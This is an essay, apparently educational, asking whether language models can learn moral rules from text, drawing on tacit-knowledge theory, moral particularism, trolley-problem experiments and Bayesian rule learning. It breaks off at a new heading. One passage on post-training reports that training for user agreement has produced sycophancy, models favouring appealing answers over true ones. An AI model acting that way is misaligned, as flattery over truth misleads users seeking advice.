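# Can Moral Rules Be Learned from Text? Statistical Learning, Tacit Knowledge and Unexplained Judgement

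## What it means to learn morality from text

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce language from a very large body of text, which researchers call a corpus. People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on these models, for facts and for moral advice, such as whether to report a colleague or what to say to a grieving friend. Some critics argue that text cannot teach a program morality, because much of what people know about right and wrong is never written down and because a model cannot explain the judgements it gives.

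If a friend gives a dull speech at a wedding and asks how it went, "Lovely" is a kind white lie. If the friend asks again a month later, because a conference wants the same speech and a job may depend on it, the same answer is close to a betrayal. Most adults feel the difference at once, but few could write down the rule behind it. The rule "A lie is fine when it spares someone's feelings" allows both answers. Adding "and does no harm" makes the rule depend on a judgement about harm that nobody has written down either.

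Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, uses the sociology of science to make the critics' case. Children learn moral concepts at home along with spoken language, in what sociologists call primary socialisation. They learn written language later, at school, and specialist knowledge after that. A language model starts most of the way through the school stage and never has the home stage. Collins suggests that a child's sense of truth begins when a carer calls the same object by the same name every time, whereas the internet offers "every possible option and opinion". In Collins's view, even a newborn who could read would form no stable picture of the world if given the internet in place of a family.

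The part about infants is speculation, as Collins acknowledges, and the argument also has to explain why models write such good English when they had no home in which to learn it. The proposed answer is that nearly everyone who writes online writes fluently, so the grammar in their text is consistent, while they contradict each other on matters of substance. The argument therefore depends on how much writers agree, which varies with the moral question. For example, people online fight over abortion, but hardly anyone defends mocking a stranger's stammer.

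### How a language model learns

Training begins with prediction. A program cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model takes in a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. The training procedure compares this forecast with the token that the human writer actually used, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network) so that this token would have scored a little higher. In symbols, training pushes down the average of

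−log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it, having seen the tokens before it. The quantity is zero when the model was certain of the right token, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Repeated over an immense corpus, this is pretraining.

Collins gives the example of a computer that completes "What is the highest mountain in t" with "he world". A moral example works the same way. After "She hated the scarf, but she told her grandmother it was", a model that gives "lovely" a higher probability than "itchy" has learned something about grandmothers, presents and tact, though no one labelled the sentence as a permissible lie. Collins calls this "implicit supervision", meaning that the model finds a pattern that people put in the text.

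After pretraining, a model will continue a cruel text as readily as a kind one, so developers add post-training. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people write sample answers and rank several of the model's own. A reward model learns to predict those rankings, and the developer adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. According to *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, training that rewards agreement with users' beliefs has also produced sycophancy, in which models favour appealing answers over true ones. In easy cases involving white lies, this habit of pleasing people looks just like tact.

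Programmers built the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s by interviewing specialists and turning what they said into coded rules. Anyone could read and dispute these rules, but the specialists had to be able to state them, and the programs did not adapt as society changed. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) calls this rule-writing approach top-down and observes that it often struggles in complex situations. Bottom-up methods learn from large collections of human moral judgements, as the Delphi system did from 1.7 million annotations, and hybrid methods balance learned norms against guiding principles. Pretraining is even more bottom-up than Delphi's method because it uses ordinary prose that nobody has labelled for right and wrong.

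Current chatbots are hybrids, because their developers also choose principles, labels and thresholds. *Governing AI through character*, a study of the public texts of the AI company Anthropic, calls the result "moral compression", in which varied moral languages and local disagreements shrink into a portable principle, a score or an ordered list. A chatbot's good answer about the wedding speech is therefore weak evidence that it learned this from text, since it may have learned it from a human rater. But the rater could have passed on the judgement without stating a rule or a reason, just by picking the kinder of two answers.

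### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do or judge but do not, or cannot, put into words. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a face they know among a million others but usually cannot tell how they do it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical essay on Collins's theory, points out that Polanyi's slogan is ambiguous, because "cannot tell" may mean either "cannot tell now" or "cannot ever tell".

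Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, deals with the ambiguity by dividing tacit knowledge according to what keeps it unspoken.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken because of the relationships between people. Someone may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not realize that a newcomer needs to be told. In the 1970s Collins visited British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser and found that no scientist succeeded from written sources alone. Some built working lasers without knowing that the length of an electrical lead mattered. Their leads were short enough because they had copied a design that worked.

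Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Polanyi gave a formula for balancing, in which the radius of the corrective curve should vary with the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. Cyclists don't use this formula to ride, though a fast enough robot might.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. It includes the rules of a language and the understandings that let cyclists and drivers share a road. A salute is the same movement every time, but a greeting has to suit the company, and one that is right in one setting may seem like a joke or an insult in another. Collins holds that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but that they cannot spell out collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee". He includes the qualification deliberately, because a future science of the social might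 make this possible.

Telling a single white lie can draw on all of these kinds of knowledge. Knowing which subjects upset a particular grandmother is relational knowledge, which the family could write down but never has. Hearing the strain in a friend's voice is at least partly somatic. Knowing what counts as betrayal between friends is collective, and on this theory, collective knowledge should worry people who build moral machines the most.

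*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins's theory confuses knowledge with the task that the knowledge is for. In the theory, building a machine to do a task is one way of making the knowledge explicit, so a bicycling robot makes bicycle-riding "not quite so tacit after all". But the robot doesn't change what human cyclists know. The objection seems right, and it applies to morality too. If a model one day matched people's judgements about white lies, that would show that a machine can learn the norm, but people would be no better able to state the rule than before.

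### Three claims that critics run together

The charge that text cannot teach morality bundles three claims, and each calls for its own evidence.

**Some moral knowledge is absent from text.** People act on it and pass it on by talk and example. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, offer a parallel from physics. In a 2014 study, Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. The physicists declined to follow it up. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and they recognised a typical attack on relativity, of a kind long "past its sell-by date". Collins and Thorne argue that experts learn to judge this way mostly through conversation in closed groups, which models cannot access. The case is good evidence about the frontier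 of a science but weaker evidence about everyday morals, which people discuss at length in novels, advice columns and forums.

Two kinds of study directly address what is absent from text. One measures reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. The other tests models on norms that a community follows but has never written down. The results of such tests can depend on when they are run. In 2023 ChatGPT failed the "Dumb Monty Hall problem", a variant of a well-known probability puzzle, and about a year later models were solving it. Collins and Thorne attribute the change to what people had written in the meantime, or to manual corrections, and deny that the models reasoned any better. The dates are also consistent with better reasoning, and only a test kept unpublished until the day it is used can distinguish the two explanations.

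**Some moral knowledge is in the text only as a pattern that nobody states.** Ten thousand stories in which characters forgive one lie and resent another may convey the distinction even if no sentence states it. A model that learned by prediction alone and then judged new cases correctly would be evidence for this claim, and the evidence would be stronger if there were also some trace of the distinction inside the network. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a precedent involving the board game Othello. A model that had learned only to predict legal moves developed an internal representation of the board, and its behaviour changed when the experimenters intervened on that representation.

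The evidence on morality is more mixed. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies that recovered moral categories from models' internal activity with simple linear methods, and others that found gaps between the principles models endorse and the verdicts they give. Freire and colleagues caution that a network does not always use the information that a researcher can decode from it. Changing the representation and checking whether the answers change, as in the Othello experiment, is a stronger test than decoding alone.

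**The philosophical thesis of uncodifiability holds that no finite set of stated rules captures what a morally competent person knows.** The evidence for it is a long record of proposed rules refuted by counterexamples, though past failures don't prove that the next attempt must fail. If the thesis is true, a program that consists of hand-written moral rules cannot capture all of that knowledge. The thesis is a much weaker objection to a model that learns from examples, because the model's weights are not a list of stated rules. If such a model matched competent people on case after new case, a finite set of numbers would capture the skill, even if nobody could extract a rule from them.

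So the fact that nobody can state a rule does not by itself show that text cannot teach it. Native speakers cannot state most of the grammatical rules they follow, yet Collins agrees that models learn fluent language from text. Conversely, a family secret is easy to state, but models cannot learn it from text because no corpus contains it.

### What people judge and what is right

A descriptive claim is about what people judge to be right, while a normative claim is about what is right. Text is clearly a source of descriptive knowledge, and some researchers use it only for that. In *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) collected about 32,000 real-life anecdotes from a Reddit forum where members vote on who was in the wrong, and used models to predict how the votes would divide. In one anecdote, the writer shuts the door on an insurance salesperson with a quick "not interested". All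 seven recorded votes blamed the salesperson. A model that predicts this result is correct about how the forum's members judge the case, but their judgement may still be wrong.

A predicted probability of one half can reflect either uncertainty about what people think or a confident prediction that they are split. Lourie and colleagues changed the final layer of their models to separate the two cases. The distinction is useful for white lies, because people disagree about some of them.

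Talat, Blix and colleagues argue in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that a system which gives moral verdicts cannot only describe moral opinion. To call an act wrong is to say that people ought not to do it, whatever the system's builders intended. A survey of opinion should find conflicting judgements, but they cannot all guide the same act. Averaging them does not help, because ethics changes through debate and dissent from accepted views, and an average only reflects current opinion. The argument applies fully to bare verdicts, but less to an answer such as "all seven forum members blamed the salesperson", which is still a report. A chatbot that replies "tell your friend the truth about the speech" is giving advice, and that advice is not correct just because it accurately reflects public opinion.

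### Acceptable answers and good reasons

A language model may use the wrong process to reach a moral answer that everyone accepts. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance from moral competence. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of co-author Joshua May's university, defines performance as producing morally appropriate outputs and competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The distinction is adapted from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language from its use on a given occasion. In people, competence often explains performance. Freire and colleagues note that inferring competence from performance is unsafe for language models, whose good answers may have another source.

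Haas and colleagues call this worry the facsimile problem. As Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) summarise it in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, a model may imitate the surface form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Models have been trained on the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them, so a fluent discussion of a famous case is weak evidence of moral competence. The *Nature* paper calls for new cases that are unlikely to closely resemble anything in the training data, and for versions of each case that differ in one respect at a time. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. In the wedding speech case, a competent judge should give the same verdict if the caterer changes, but a different one if the friend's job comes to depend on the answer.

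Early results on the first half of that test are poor. Libert and colleagues gave nine leading models three invented workplace dilemmas and reworded each dilemma without changing anything morally relevant. In the most extreme case, rewording alone changed how often a model chose a given action by 99 percentage points. None of the nine models was coherent across all three dilemmas.

Researchers disagree about how much moral competence should require. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, and they criticise existing tests because the morally relevant features are already marked for the model. Freire and colleagues describe a much stronger sense of competence, which includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and conclude that current models lack it. Better answers from models could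 not change that conclusion, because it is not based on their answers. The definition in the *Nature* paper is more useful for testing what models can learn from text, since an experimenter can vary the reasons in a case and see whether the model's judgement changes accordingly.

That definition does not require anyone to state the reasons. The wedding guest who says "lovely" on the night and tells the truth a month later is responding to the right things, even if the guest's only explanation is that it felt different. So whether a model can give a well-written rationale, meaning the reason a person or model states for a judgement, does not show whether it is competent.

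## Moral knowledge that people use but cannot state

A wedding guest tells a kind lie on the night, tells the truth a month later and can explain neither choice. On one old view of ethics, this is a normal example of moral knowledge. Defenders of this view hold that no set of stated rules could contain what such a person knows. Some critics of artificial intelligence go further and conclude that no machine could learn it. Serious arguments support the claim about rules, but the claim about machines does not follow from it.

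### Why the rules run out

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, calls this kind of knowledge practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about how to live. It differs from science, which proves things that could not be otherwise, because action deals with particular situations that could have gone another way. Practical wisdom therefore requires more than general knowledge. Someone who knows that light meat is wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for a person's health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. People learn particulars through years of experience, so Aristotle thinks young people can be mathematicians but cannot have practical wisdom. The wise person has to see what a situation calls for, in something like the way people see that a figure is a triangle. Aristotle says that young people have no conviction about subjects whose first principles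 come from experience and "merely use the proper language", which is close to what critics now say about chatbots.

This does not yet show that rules must fail, because "Chicken is wholesome" is a sentence, and a patient author could write down thousands more like it. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, gives the rest of the argument that they must fail.

McDowell begins by claiming that a kind person knows something. Kind people reliably behave kindly, and they do so because the situation calls for it, so they must be aware of what it calls for. They need no special vocabulary for this and can simply think of the act as "the thing to do".

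Kindness also cannot be a separate skill with its own rule. Sometimes a plan will upset one person, but what matters is that another person has a right to it, so someone who always spared people's feelings would act wrongly. A kind person has to be able to recognise such cases. Since any moral consideration can arise alongside any other, McDowell concludes that the virtues are all parts of a single ability to recognise what a situation requires.

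If this ability consisted of rules, every correct judgement could be deduced from a rule and the facts. For example, if promises must be kept and this is a promise, then it must be kept. McDowell denies that any reasonably adult moral outlook has that form. He argues that however carefully people wrote out their code, there would be cases in which applying it mechanically struck them as wrong. They would not necessarily have changed their minds, because their view had never fitted the code.

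The whole argument depends on this premise, and McDowell gives little direct support for it beyond Aristotle's remark that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. He spends most of the paper answering one reason to reject it, the thought that consistency requires a rule. If no rule connects the guest's lie with the guest's later honesty, good judgement may seem no different from whim.

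The reply comes from Wittgenstein. Suppose someone learning to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008. Everything the learner had written, and everything they had said about the rule, was compatible with that continuation. People are still right to expect 1002, but no formula in the learner's head justifies this. McDowell, following the philosopher Stanley Cavell, says the expectation rests on a shared sense of what is similar to what, which people have because they live similar lives. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, moral judgement is no less rational for depending on it openly. McDowell admits that the comparison is limited, since ethics has many hard cases and mathematics has none.

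When people disagree about a hard case and have no arguments left, they say "But don't you see?" McDowell thinks discussion can still help at this point, because a skilful description of the case, or a reminder of what a concept is for, can change how someone sees it. Novels, letters and advice columns are full of such descriptions. So even on McDowell's account, people do a good deal of moral teaching in words, although what they say never amounts to a moral code.

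### Ethics as a skill

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and Stuart Dreyfus, an engineer, reached a similar conclusion by looking at how people learn to drive and to play chess. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1991), in *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise*, describe five stages:

- Novices follow rules about things that anyone can recognise without experience, such as changing gear at a certain speed.
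- Advanced beginners also use maxims about things that only examples can teach, such as the sound of a straining engine.
- Competent performers choose a plan so that they can ignore most of the details, and they feel it in the stomach when the plan fails.
- Proficient performers see at once what matters but still have to work out what to do about it.
- Experts see what to do and do it, usually without deliberating.

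In Dreyfus and Dreyfus's moral example, a child learns the rule "never lie". A killer asks where the child's friend is, the child tells the truth, and the friend dies. Feeling guilt and regret, the child adopts a maxim that allows lying when the truth might seriously hurt someone. That maxim also leads to regret. With enough experience, the child grows into an adult who lies or tells the truth as the situation requires, without consulting any maxim. Principles remain useful to beginners, and to experts in emergencies unlike any they have met, though Dreyfus and Dreyfus expect the resulting decisions to be crude.

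They claim only that if ethical conduct is a skill like driving, it should develop in the same way. To support the skill model, they describe a test with Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan had to add up numbers that arrived as beeps, about one per second, while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. He still more than held his own. The test suggests that strong players don't need conscious analysis to find good moves, but it involved only one player and doesn't rule out that they follow rules unconsciously.

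The analogy is weakest on what counts as success. A chess player wins or loses, and a driver gets round the bend or skids. In ethics, Dreyfus and Dreyfus say, expert performance is what people already accepted as ethical experts do and approve. This is circular, and the circularity matters if the accepted experts are wrong, though Dreyfus and Dreyfus regard it as harmless. Selinger and Crease (2002), in *Dreyfus on expertise*, object that on Dreyfus's account one would never imagine that experts could endanger society. A model that learned from approved conduct would have the same problem, because it would have no independent check on the people who approved that conduct.

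### The case for principles

Moral generalists think that morality is best understood through principles. Moral particularists deny this, but they need not hold that there are no principles at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a cautious version on which principles are "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need.

Generalists can reply that a principle may serve as either a standard or a guide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), a standard explains why acts are right or wrong, while a guide helps people decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market but is useless as advice, whereas "have a diversified portfolio" is advice people can follow. Many utilitarians treat the principle of maximising happiness as a standard and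 tell people to live by ordinary maxims. On this view, a principle could be correct even if good people never think about it. McDowell's description of how good people think would not refute such a principle, although his point about exceptions might.

Another reply is to make the principles less ambitious. Väyrynen, in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, observes that most people expect a rule such as "do not hurt others" to need refining, since hurting someone in self-defence is permissible, but still think that a similar principle is correct. The philosopher W. D. Ross claimed only that there is always some reason to do certain kinds of act, such as acts of gratitude. When such duties conflict, Ross did not think it useful to look for an exceptionless rule about which one wins. A moral code of this sort could be short and true, but it would leave to judgement the wedding guest's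 conflict between kindness and honesty.

Jonathan Dancy, the most prominent particularist, rejects even Ross's modest rules, arguing that a fact's moral force can change with the context. For example, a remark's humor may be a reason to make it at a party but a reason not to make it at a funeral. Richard Holton takes a position in between, holding that each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all.

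Particularists and their opponents usually accept supervenience, the claim that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral respect. Supervenience guarantees some true generalisations from non-moral facts to moral verdicts, but these may be enormously long lists of alternatives, full of irrelevant detail. Most philosophers refuse to call them principles because they explain nothing. *Virtues and rules* argues that accepting supervenience leaves little to dispute, since particularists then accept rules too and disagree only about how fine-grained the rules are.

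For machine learning, the concession matters more than the dispute. A program that predicts moral verdicts needs a workable method of getting from the facts of a case to the verdict, but the method need not be short or illuminating. Supervenience implies that there is a pattern to approximate, but it does not guarantee that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples, or that written descriptions contain the facts that the pattern depends on.

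### From rules to machines

A critic who argues that machines cannot learn morality because it cannot be codified must also assume that a machine can do only what someone has stated in rules. This assumption holds for expert systems, which Dreyfus and Dreyfus had in mind when they compared the novice driver to "a computer following a program". It does not hold for neural networks, whose weights are not stated rules, so uncodifiability is mainly an objection to hand-coded ethics.

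Héder (2026), in *Knowing your robot*, argues that a machine's code expresses the programmer's knowledge rather than the machine's. This is a reply to the objection that a network is still a computer program, and so a set of explicit instructions. He compares calling a trained machine a follower of explicit instructions to calling an insect's DNA a set of instructions that the insect follows. The reply works for learned systems, because their programmers wrote the learning procedure but not what the systems learned. Héder also concludes that autonomous robots have tacit knowledge, at least at the level of animals. Unlike his point about code, this conclusion depends on Polanyi's theory that new properties emerge in complex systems, which philosophers have criticised much more than the idea of tacit knowledge itself.

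Cheng (2026) goes further in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, arguing that the structure of tacit knowledge makes it impossible to write down as rules. The paper's main example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for Ding's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last stroke, which depends on the previous angle. Cheng argues that separate if-then rules cannot capture quantities that depend on one another continuously, and that language models succeed because they store knowledge in continuous parameters. Moral considerations depend on one another in a similar way. The weight of a friend's feelings about the speech depends on what is at stake for the friend, which depends on who else is going to tell the truth.

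Cheng also offers a proof by contradiction. If human-readable rules could describe everything a language model does, those rules would amount to an expert system. But expert systems are weaker than language models, so no such rules can exist.

The proof fails because history shows only that the expert systems people built were weaker. A rule set that described a whole language model would be vastly larger than any of them, and nobody has shown that it would be weak. The argument from continuity also has a gap, since mathematicians routinely describe continuously coupled quantities with differential equations, and enough discrete rules can approximate a smooth relationship very closely. Cheng even allows that "in theory" a sufficiently thick manual could cover every branch, before calling the task impossible in principle. The practical claim that nobody can write the manual, but a network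 can acquire the skill without it, still stands. It is enough to show that morality's rules being impossible to write down would not make morality impossible to learn.

Even if people cannot state some of their moral knowledge, machines need not learn all their ethics from examples. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati warned against learning everything this way in a 2021 article in Communications of the ACM, *Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge*. Early AI handled tasks that people could explain, such as chess, and failed at tasks they could not explain, such as recognising faces. Learning from data solved face recognition, and researchers then began to use it even where explicit knowledge was available. One team trained a system on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, whose rules are simple. Companies turned their written procedures into data so that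 a machine could learn the procedures from the data. Kambhampati compares this to a new employee who refuses to be told how the company works and insists on finding out by watching.

The comparison applies to morals. People have stated many norms well, including the rules of informed consent and the terms of a promise, and when a system receives such a norm in words, its users can check and dispute it. Kambhampati wrote before there were chatbots that take instructions in plain English, and developers now give their models written principles. But one of his examples is still a fair warning about what models learn from data. A commercially approved system for detecting skin cancer made mistakes when surgeons' ink marks appeared beside harmless moles. A model might likewise learn to condemn the words that usually surround cruelty instead of cruelty itself.

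A better objection to learned ethics, found in McDowell and in Dreyfus and Dreyfus, does not depend on rules: the learner must share a human background with the teachers. McDowell's pupil can handle new cases after seeing a few instances and hearing some talk about them, but only "against a background of common human nature and shared forms of life". Dreyfus and Dreyfus require the learner to find the same situations similar as the experts do, and to feel regret at the right moments. A language model has no childhood and, as far as anyone knows, feels no regret. But it has millions of instances where a child has a few, and a great deal of the talk about them. Whether quantity can make up for the missing background is an empirical question that these arguments cannot settle. They do give a reason for caution about tests. A person who has judged a hundred cases well will probably judge the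 next one well, because people share so much, but a model with the same record could go wrong on the next case, like Wittgenstein's pupil who adds 2 correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004.

### Principles that people follow but do not state

The philosophers drew mainly on their own experience of judging. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested how far ordinary people can state the principles behind their verdicts. They looked at three principles:

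- Harm caused by an action is worse than the same harm caused by an omission.
- Harm through physical contact is worse than the same harm without contact.
- Harm used as a means to a goal is worse than the same harm foreseen as a side effect.

The researchers wrote 18 pairs of scenarios, six for each principle, so that the two scenarios in a pair differed in only one of these respects. A scenario could be used in several pairs. In one scenario, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and Evan can pull a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into its path, where his body will slow it. Jeff can save the five by *not* pulling a lever that would stop the man from falling, so his case differs from Evan's only in being an omission rather than an action. Frank has to push the man with his hands, which adds contact. Dennis can pull a lever that diverts the boxcar to a side track but, as a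 side effect, drops a man in front of it. Evan needs the man's body to save the five, whereas Dennis's plan would work without the man.

On a public website, 332 people rated what each character did, from 1 ("forbidden") through 4 ("permissible") to 7 ("obligatory"). Most were from the United States, Canada or Britain, and a quarter had some formal education in moral philosophy. Their average ratings differed in the predicted direction in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. Some differences were small. Evan's action, for instance, was rated half a point below Dennis's and about one point above Frank's.

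The participants then saw up to five pairs again, side by side, and explained why they had rated one scenario as more permissible than the other. Cushman and colleagues asked only about pairs that a participant had judged in line with the principle. They discarded 65 unusable answers and coded the remaining 526. A justification counted as sufficient if it mentioned a factual difference between the two scenarios, claimed or implied that the judgement rested on this difference, and could account for the ratings. It did not have to name the principle the researchers had in mind, though 95% of the sufficient answers relied on it.

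| Share of justifications that… | Action or omission | Contact or no contact | Means or side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| were sufficient | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| gave a principle that did not fit the ratings | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| expressed uncertainty about how to justify them | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| denied any moral difference | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| blamed a slip or added facts to the story | 10% | 32% | 29% |

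An answer could fall under more than one heading, and after correcting for chance, the two coders agreed poorly about which principles failed to fit. The gap between 81% and 32% is too large for these problems to matter much. The gap also remained when the researchers controlled for the size of the difference in ratings, so people were not simply better at explaining their stronger reactions.

Most people could identify physical contact as the difference between the cases, but some rejected it as a basis for moral judgement once they had noticed it. One wrote, "I guess I was fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive". Cushman and colleagues think that these participants judged by intuition and worked out the principle afterwards. They point out that the same may have happened with actions and omissions, because people who can explain a judgement well afterwards did not necessarily reason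 that way when they made it. Their method is therefore better at showing that a principle was not consciously available than at showing that it was.

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, used the same website to reach about 5,000 people in 120 countries, again with a strong bias towards English speakers. In one scenario, Denise can turn a runaway train onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In another, Frank can shove a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the train. Counting only the first scenario each person saw, 89% thought Denise's act was permissible and 11% thought Frank's was. The gap appeared in every age, sex, religious, educational and national group large enough to test.

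These two cases differ in several ways, so Hauser and colleagues wrote a closer pair. Ned can throw a switch that sends the train onto a side track, where a heavy man will slow it down and give five others time to escape. Oscar can throw the same switch, but on his side track a heavy object will slow the train, and a man happens to be standing in front of the object. Fifty-six per cent said it was permissible for Ned to throw the switch, against 72% for Oscar. The printed texts also differ in that the driver faints only in Oscar's, but that hardly seems enough to produce the gap.

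Most participants could not explain these contrasts. The researchers counted an explanation as sufficient if it based the judgement on any correct factual difference between the cases, however irrelevant it looked, but only 30% of the 330 usable explanations for Denise and Frank met this standard. Among people who had read some moral philosophy, the figure was 41%. For Ned and Oscar, only 3 of 23 explanations were sufficient. This last result is less reliable because the researchers started with 68 people who judged the two cases differently and dropped 45 whose answers at least one coder judged to be blank or to add assumptions to the story. A participant who really assumed that a man's body cannot stop a train did have a reason for judging the cases differently, although the assumption changed the story.

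Hauser and colleagues distinguish the operative principles that guide people's judgements from the expressed principles that people cite. On this evidence the two often differ, so some moral knowledge is tacit in the ordinary sense that people use it without being able to state it. But the same evidence does not support the claim that such knowledge cannot be codified. Most participants could not state the principle about means and side effects, but philosophers have discussed it for decades as the doctrine of double effect, and it can be written in one sentence. A language model that treats Ned and Oscar differently could have learned to do so from ordinary stories or from a philosophy article.

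### Moral dumbfounding

An earlier and more famous example of judgement without reasons comes from Jonathan Haidt's studies, in which people heard about acts such as sex between an adult brother and sister. In the best-known story, the pair use contraception, keep the sex secret and come to no harm. Many people were sure that the act was wrong and did not change their minds even as their reasons failed one after another. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that people judge by intuition and mostly use reasoning to defend the judgement afterwards.

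Cushman and colleagues object that Haidt never showed that the judgements required anything beyond a plain ban on sex between siblings. All the participants could state that rule, but they could not give a further reason for it. Most people would be equally unable to explain why harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions. Rules are hard to find in text when people cannot state them, not when people merely cannot defend them, and the incest taboo is among the easiest moral rules to learn from books.

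Later researchers questioned whether the participants had really run out of reasons. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, found that many people did not believe the story's claim that no harm would follow. Someone who expects harm has a reason for their judgement, even if the experimenter has ruled harm out. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for Moral Dumbfounding*, found some people who admitted that they had no reason or just repeated that the act was wrong, but the proportion varied with the story and with how the researchers asked. Dumbfounding probably occurs, but less often than its fame suggests, and the matched scenarios are better evidence of unstated principles.

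### What a record of judgements can hold

The researchers in both trolley studies found the principles in the ratings before they read any explanations. Anyone who sorted the 2,612 first answers about Ned and Oscar by whether the man's death was a means or a side effect would see the 16-point gap. The people who gave those answers did not need to know that the distinction existed. Most of them may not even have applied it consistently, since only about 6% of people who judged both cases in one session judged them differently. People's judgements can therefore follow a principle that none of them states, and the principle may be detectable in a large set of judgements even when its effect on any one person is weak.

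Finding the principle behind people's verdicts is harder without a designed experiment. The verdicts on Denise and Frank fit at least three explanations because Frank, unlike Denise, uses the man as a means, touches him and exposes him to a new danger instead of redirecting an existing one. A learner with only those verdicts could not tell which difference mattered. The Ned and Oscar cases separate the explanations because researchers wrote them to do so, but ordinary stories and arguments rarely come in such closely matched pairs.

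A successful learner would also pick up principles that people would rather not have. People rate harm as worse when it involves physical contact, and a program trained on the ratings alone would reproduce this. The ratings would not show that some of the raters, when they saw the two cases side by side, decided that contact should not count.

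## What statistical learning can infer about a moral rule

Children often get evidence that fits more than one rule, as does a learner who has only the verdicts on Denise and Frank. A child who hears people scolded for breaking promises could conclude that nobody may break a promise, or that everyone must also stop others from breaking theirs. People usually settle on the first rule, although hardly anyone tells them that the second is wrong.

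In his 2021 book *Rational rules*, Nichols argues that children can infer the distinction between doing something and allowing it by general-purpose statistical reasoning, whereas some theorists conclude that the distinction is innate. If Nichols is right, examples can contain more information about a moral rule than anyone has put into words, which is what a defender of learning from text needs to show.

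### The size principle

*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) explains the main idea with a game. A friend on the phone owns dice with between 6 and 10 sides. She picks one at random, rolls it 12 times and gets a number below 6 every time. The task is to work out which die she is using, although any of them could have produced those rolls.

A six-sided die lands on any given number with probability 1/6, and a ten-sided die with probability 1/10. The rolls are independent, so the exact sequence has probability (1/6)¹² with the first die and (1/10)¹² with the second. Dividing one by the other gives

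(1/6)¹² ÷ (1/10)¹² = (10/6)¹² ≈ 459

The rolls favour the six-sided die over the ten-sided one by about 459 to 1. Half the faces of the ten-sided die show 6 or more, so it would be very unlikely to land on none of them in 12 rolls. A seven-sided die is harder to rule out, because the rolls favour the six-sided die over it by only about 6 to 1.

Psychologists call this the size principle: among the hypotheses that fit the evidence, the one that allows the fewest possibilities gains the most from each example. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, write the probability of the data D under a hypothesis h as

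p(D | h) = [1 / size(h)]ⁿ

where n is the number of examples and size(h) measures how much the hypothesis covers. Bayes's rule multiplies this by the prior, which is the probability that the learner gave the hypothesis before seeing any examples.

Suppose a child is trying to learn whether a rule is "do not do X" or "do not do or allow X", and the wider rule covers twice as many cases. If the child sees violations drawn at random from everything the true rule forbids, any particular case of doing X is twice as probable under the narrow rule as under the wide one. After six violations, all of them cases of doing X, the evidence favours the narrow rule by 2⁶, or 64 to 1. A child who initially thought the two rules equally likely should now be about 98% sure that allowing X is not against the rule, even though nobody has mentioned allowing.

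Nichols applies the same reasoning to other limits on moral rules. Some rules protect only members of the learner's own community. Others forbid causing harm on purpose but not as a side effect. In May's example, such a rule forbids making a classmate cry to create a diversion, but not setting off a fire alarm that happens to make the classmate cry. Learning the second kind of rule this way could explain how people came to judge Ned and Oscar differently without being able to say why.

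The learner uses the calculation to choose between rules it has already thought of. The calculation does not explain where the child got the concepts of an agent, an intention or an omission, so someone who thinks part of morality is innate can say these concepts are the innate part. A language model has some help with these concepts, because English has different words for killing and letting die, and writers use them in different contexts.

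### When someone has selected the examples

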